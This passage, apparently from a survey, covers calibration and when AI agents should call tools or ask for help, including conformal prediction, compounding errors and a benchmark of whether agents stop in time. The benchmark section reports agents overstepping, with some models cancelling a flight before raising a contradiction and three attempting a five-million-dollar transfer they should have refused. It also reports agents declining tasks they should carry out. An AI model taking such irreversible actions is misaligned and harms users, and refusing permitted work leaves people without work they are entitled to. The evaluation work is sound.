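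The models used this information poorly. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling a model that tools were expensive reduced necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. Starting the model's response with a sentence chosen by the probe, such as "I can solve this directly", cut calls by 38 percent and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percent. The best prompting method with similar accuracy cut calls by 4 percent. Sun and colleagues compare the probe mainly with the model's written reasoning about whether it needs a tool, so the result doesn't show that probes work better than a numerical confidence stated by the model.

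The probe also estimates only whether the model would fail alone. As with deferral to a person, a call is worthwhile only if the tool would do better. Kiyani and colleagues define the value of support as the probability that help would materially improve the agent's output. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of being wrong on each of two questions, and a database would correct 90 percent of its errors on the first and 10 percent on the second. The agent's confidence is the same on both, but the value of support is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 on the first and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 on the second. Kiyani and colleagues prove that a threshold on this value minimises the number of calls for any allowed rate of missed help. For questions with checkable answers, their usual definition counts only wrong answers that become right and ignores right answers that become wrong, which matters for a search engine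 that returns misleading pages.

No published study appears to have tested classwise or canonical calibration on tool choice, or whether a log-ratio measure improves those choices. The four actions in Zhou and colleagues' work would suit a classwise check because "ask the user" means the same thing in every case, unlike option C in a quiz, which changes with each question.

### Asking when more than one action remains

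In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), a language model gives probabilities to several possible next actions. The robot discards the unlikely ones and asks a person for help if more than one remains. Conformal prediction sets the cut-off, using a method that turns any model's scores into sets of options guaranteed to include a correct one at a chosen rate.

For a 90 percent guarantee, the cut-off can be set at the tenth lowest of the probabilities that the model gave to the right action in 99 labelled cases. If new cases come from the same source, the right action will be at or above the cut-off at least 90 percent of the time, however badly calibrated the model is. The sets of actions at or above the cut-off are smallest on average when the model gives the true probabilities for each case, so accurate probabilities reduce how often the robot has to ask.

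This rule differs from abstaining with a fixed penalty. With a cut-off of 0.25, the robot asks when its probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and acts when they are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If the probabilities are correct, its top choice has a 60 percent chance of being right in both cases, so if all wrong actions are equally bad, it should make the same decision in both.

The guarantee also applies to all cases together, so it doesn't ensure the same error rate when the robot acts alone. If a single action remains in 20 percent of cases, and the permitted misses, 10 percent of all cases, all fall among them, half of the robot's unaided actions would be wrong. In the remaining cases, success depends on the person recognising the right action, which the rule assumes will happen.

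Equivalent actions cause needless questions. If an agent assigns a probability of 0.45 to each of two identical search engines, both stay in the prediction set and the agent asks which one to use. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the method to tasks with several acceptable plans. It sets the cut-off using the most probable acceptable action at each step. This can raise the cut-off and shrink the sets, but a set still includes both or neither of two equally likely duplicates unless someone merges them first.

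### Errors over many steps

If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.99, a ten-step task succeeds about 90 percent of the time, a fifty-step task about 61 percent and a hundred-step task about 37 percent. A real agent's steps aren't independent, because each builds on the results of earlier ones.

Calibration at each step therefore doesn't give the probability that the whole task succeeds. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent gives each of two steps a probability of 0.5, and each succeeds half the time. Multiplying gives 0.25 for the task. But if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the true probability is

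$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.855, while the product of their success rates is only 0.81. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the correlation between steps was positive for both models tested, so the product understated how often an agent completed a series of steps without an error.

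An agent can instead estimate its chance of finishing the whole task and update that estimate at every step. Lin and colleagues collected these estimates from Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, as it answered 300 questions by looking up articles. At the first step, its average estimate was about 49 percent, and 66 percent of the runs succeeded. At the sixth and last step, the average was still about 45 percent, but only two of the fifteen runs that got that far succeeded.

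Pooling all the steps hides this, much as pooling two diseases hid the errors for each. The table compares the stated chance, the recalibrated chance, and a forecast based only on the current step number.

| Forecast of success | ECE, all steps together | Largest ECE at one step | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.125 | 0.289 | 0.59 |
| Stated, then recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.260 | 0.59 |
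| Step number only | 0.046 | 0.153 | 0.56 |

Recalibration makes the pooled error look almost negligible but barely reduces the largest error at a single step. Small samples exaggerate that largest error, but in simulations, chance alone rarely produced such a large gap between the two errors after recalibration. The agent's statements were also hardly better than the step number at separating successful runs from failures.

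Guarantees also weaken over several steps. If each of ten prediction sets contains the right action with probability 0.95, the chance that at least one set misses it could be as high as 50 percent. *CoFineLLM* (2025) sets the cut-off for whole missions, as earlier robotics work did. It finds the lowest probability the model gave the right action at any step of each labelled mission, and uses these lowest probabilities to choose the cut-off. One guarantee then covers the whole mission, but the cut-off is lower, so more actions remain at each step and the robot asks for help more often. *CoFineLLM* also fine-tunes the model for use with this procedure.

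### Actions that can't be undone

The same probability of error can call for different decisions at different steps. Lin and colleagues use the intervention advantage, which is the expected gain from stepping in at history h rather than letting the agent continue:

$$A_i(h) = E[U \mid \text{do}(i), h] - E[U \mid \text{continue}, h]$$

Here i is an intervention, such as asking a person, and U is the payoff from the task. Suppose an agent has a 20 percent chance of opening the wrong file, which would lower the payoff by 1, and later a 20 percent chance of sending an email to the wrong person, which would lower it by 50. Asking first prevents the error but lowers the payoff by 2. Asking before opening the file has an advantage of 0.2 × 1 − 2 = −1.8, so the agent should open it without asking. Asking before sending the email has an advantage of 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 8, so the agent should ask. Asking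 after the email is sent only lowers the payoff by 2, because it can no longer prevent the error.

The benchmark by Liu and colleagues tests whether agents stop in time. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing instruction or a contradictory record. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25 percent.

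On average, the 17 models, the newest of them from spring 2026, passed both versions of a task in 46 percent of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 59.5 percent. The models passed 81 percent of the tasks they should carry out and 59 percent of those they should not. If success on the two versions were unrelated, the models would pass both in about 48 percent of pairs, which is close to the actual average. Being able to do a task apparently barely helps an agent notice when it shouldn't do it.

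The agents were no more careful when an action would change something. They correctly held back on 58.5 percent of tasks that involved changes, such as deleting a file or sending money, and on 61.8 percent of tasks that asked only for information. A user who would lose more from wrong changes would want the opposite. The benchmark records actions, not probabilities, so it can't show whether the agents underestimated the risk or ignored it. But in 74 percent of the failed runs where the problem emerged only during the work, the agent had already received the tool result that revealed it.

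Sometimes the only mistake was the order of the steps. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before mentioning the contradiction. In another task, three models tried to transfer five million dollars when they should have refused, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.
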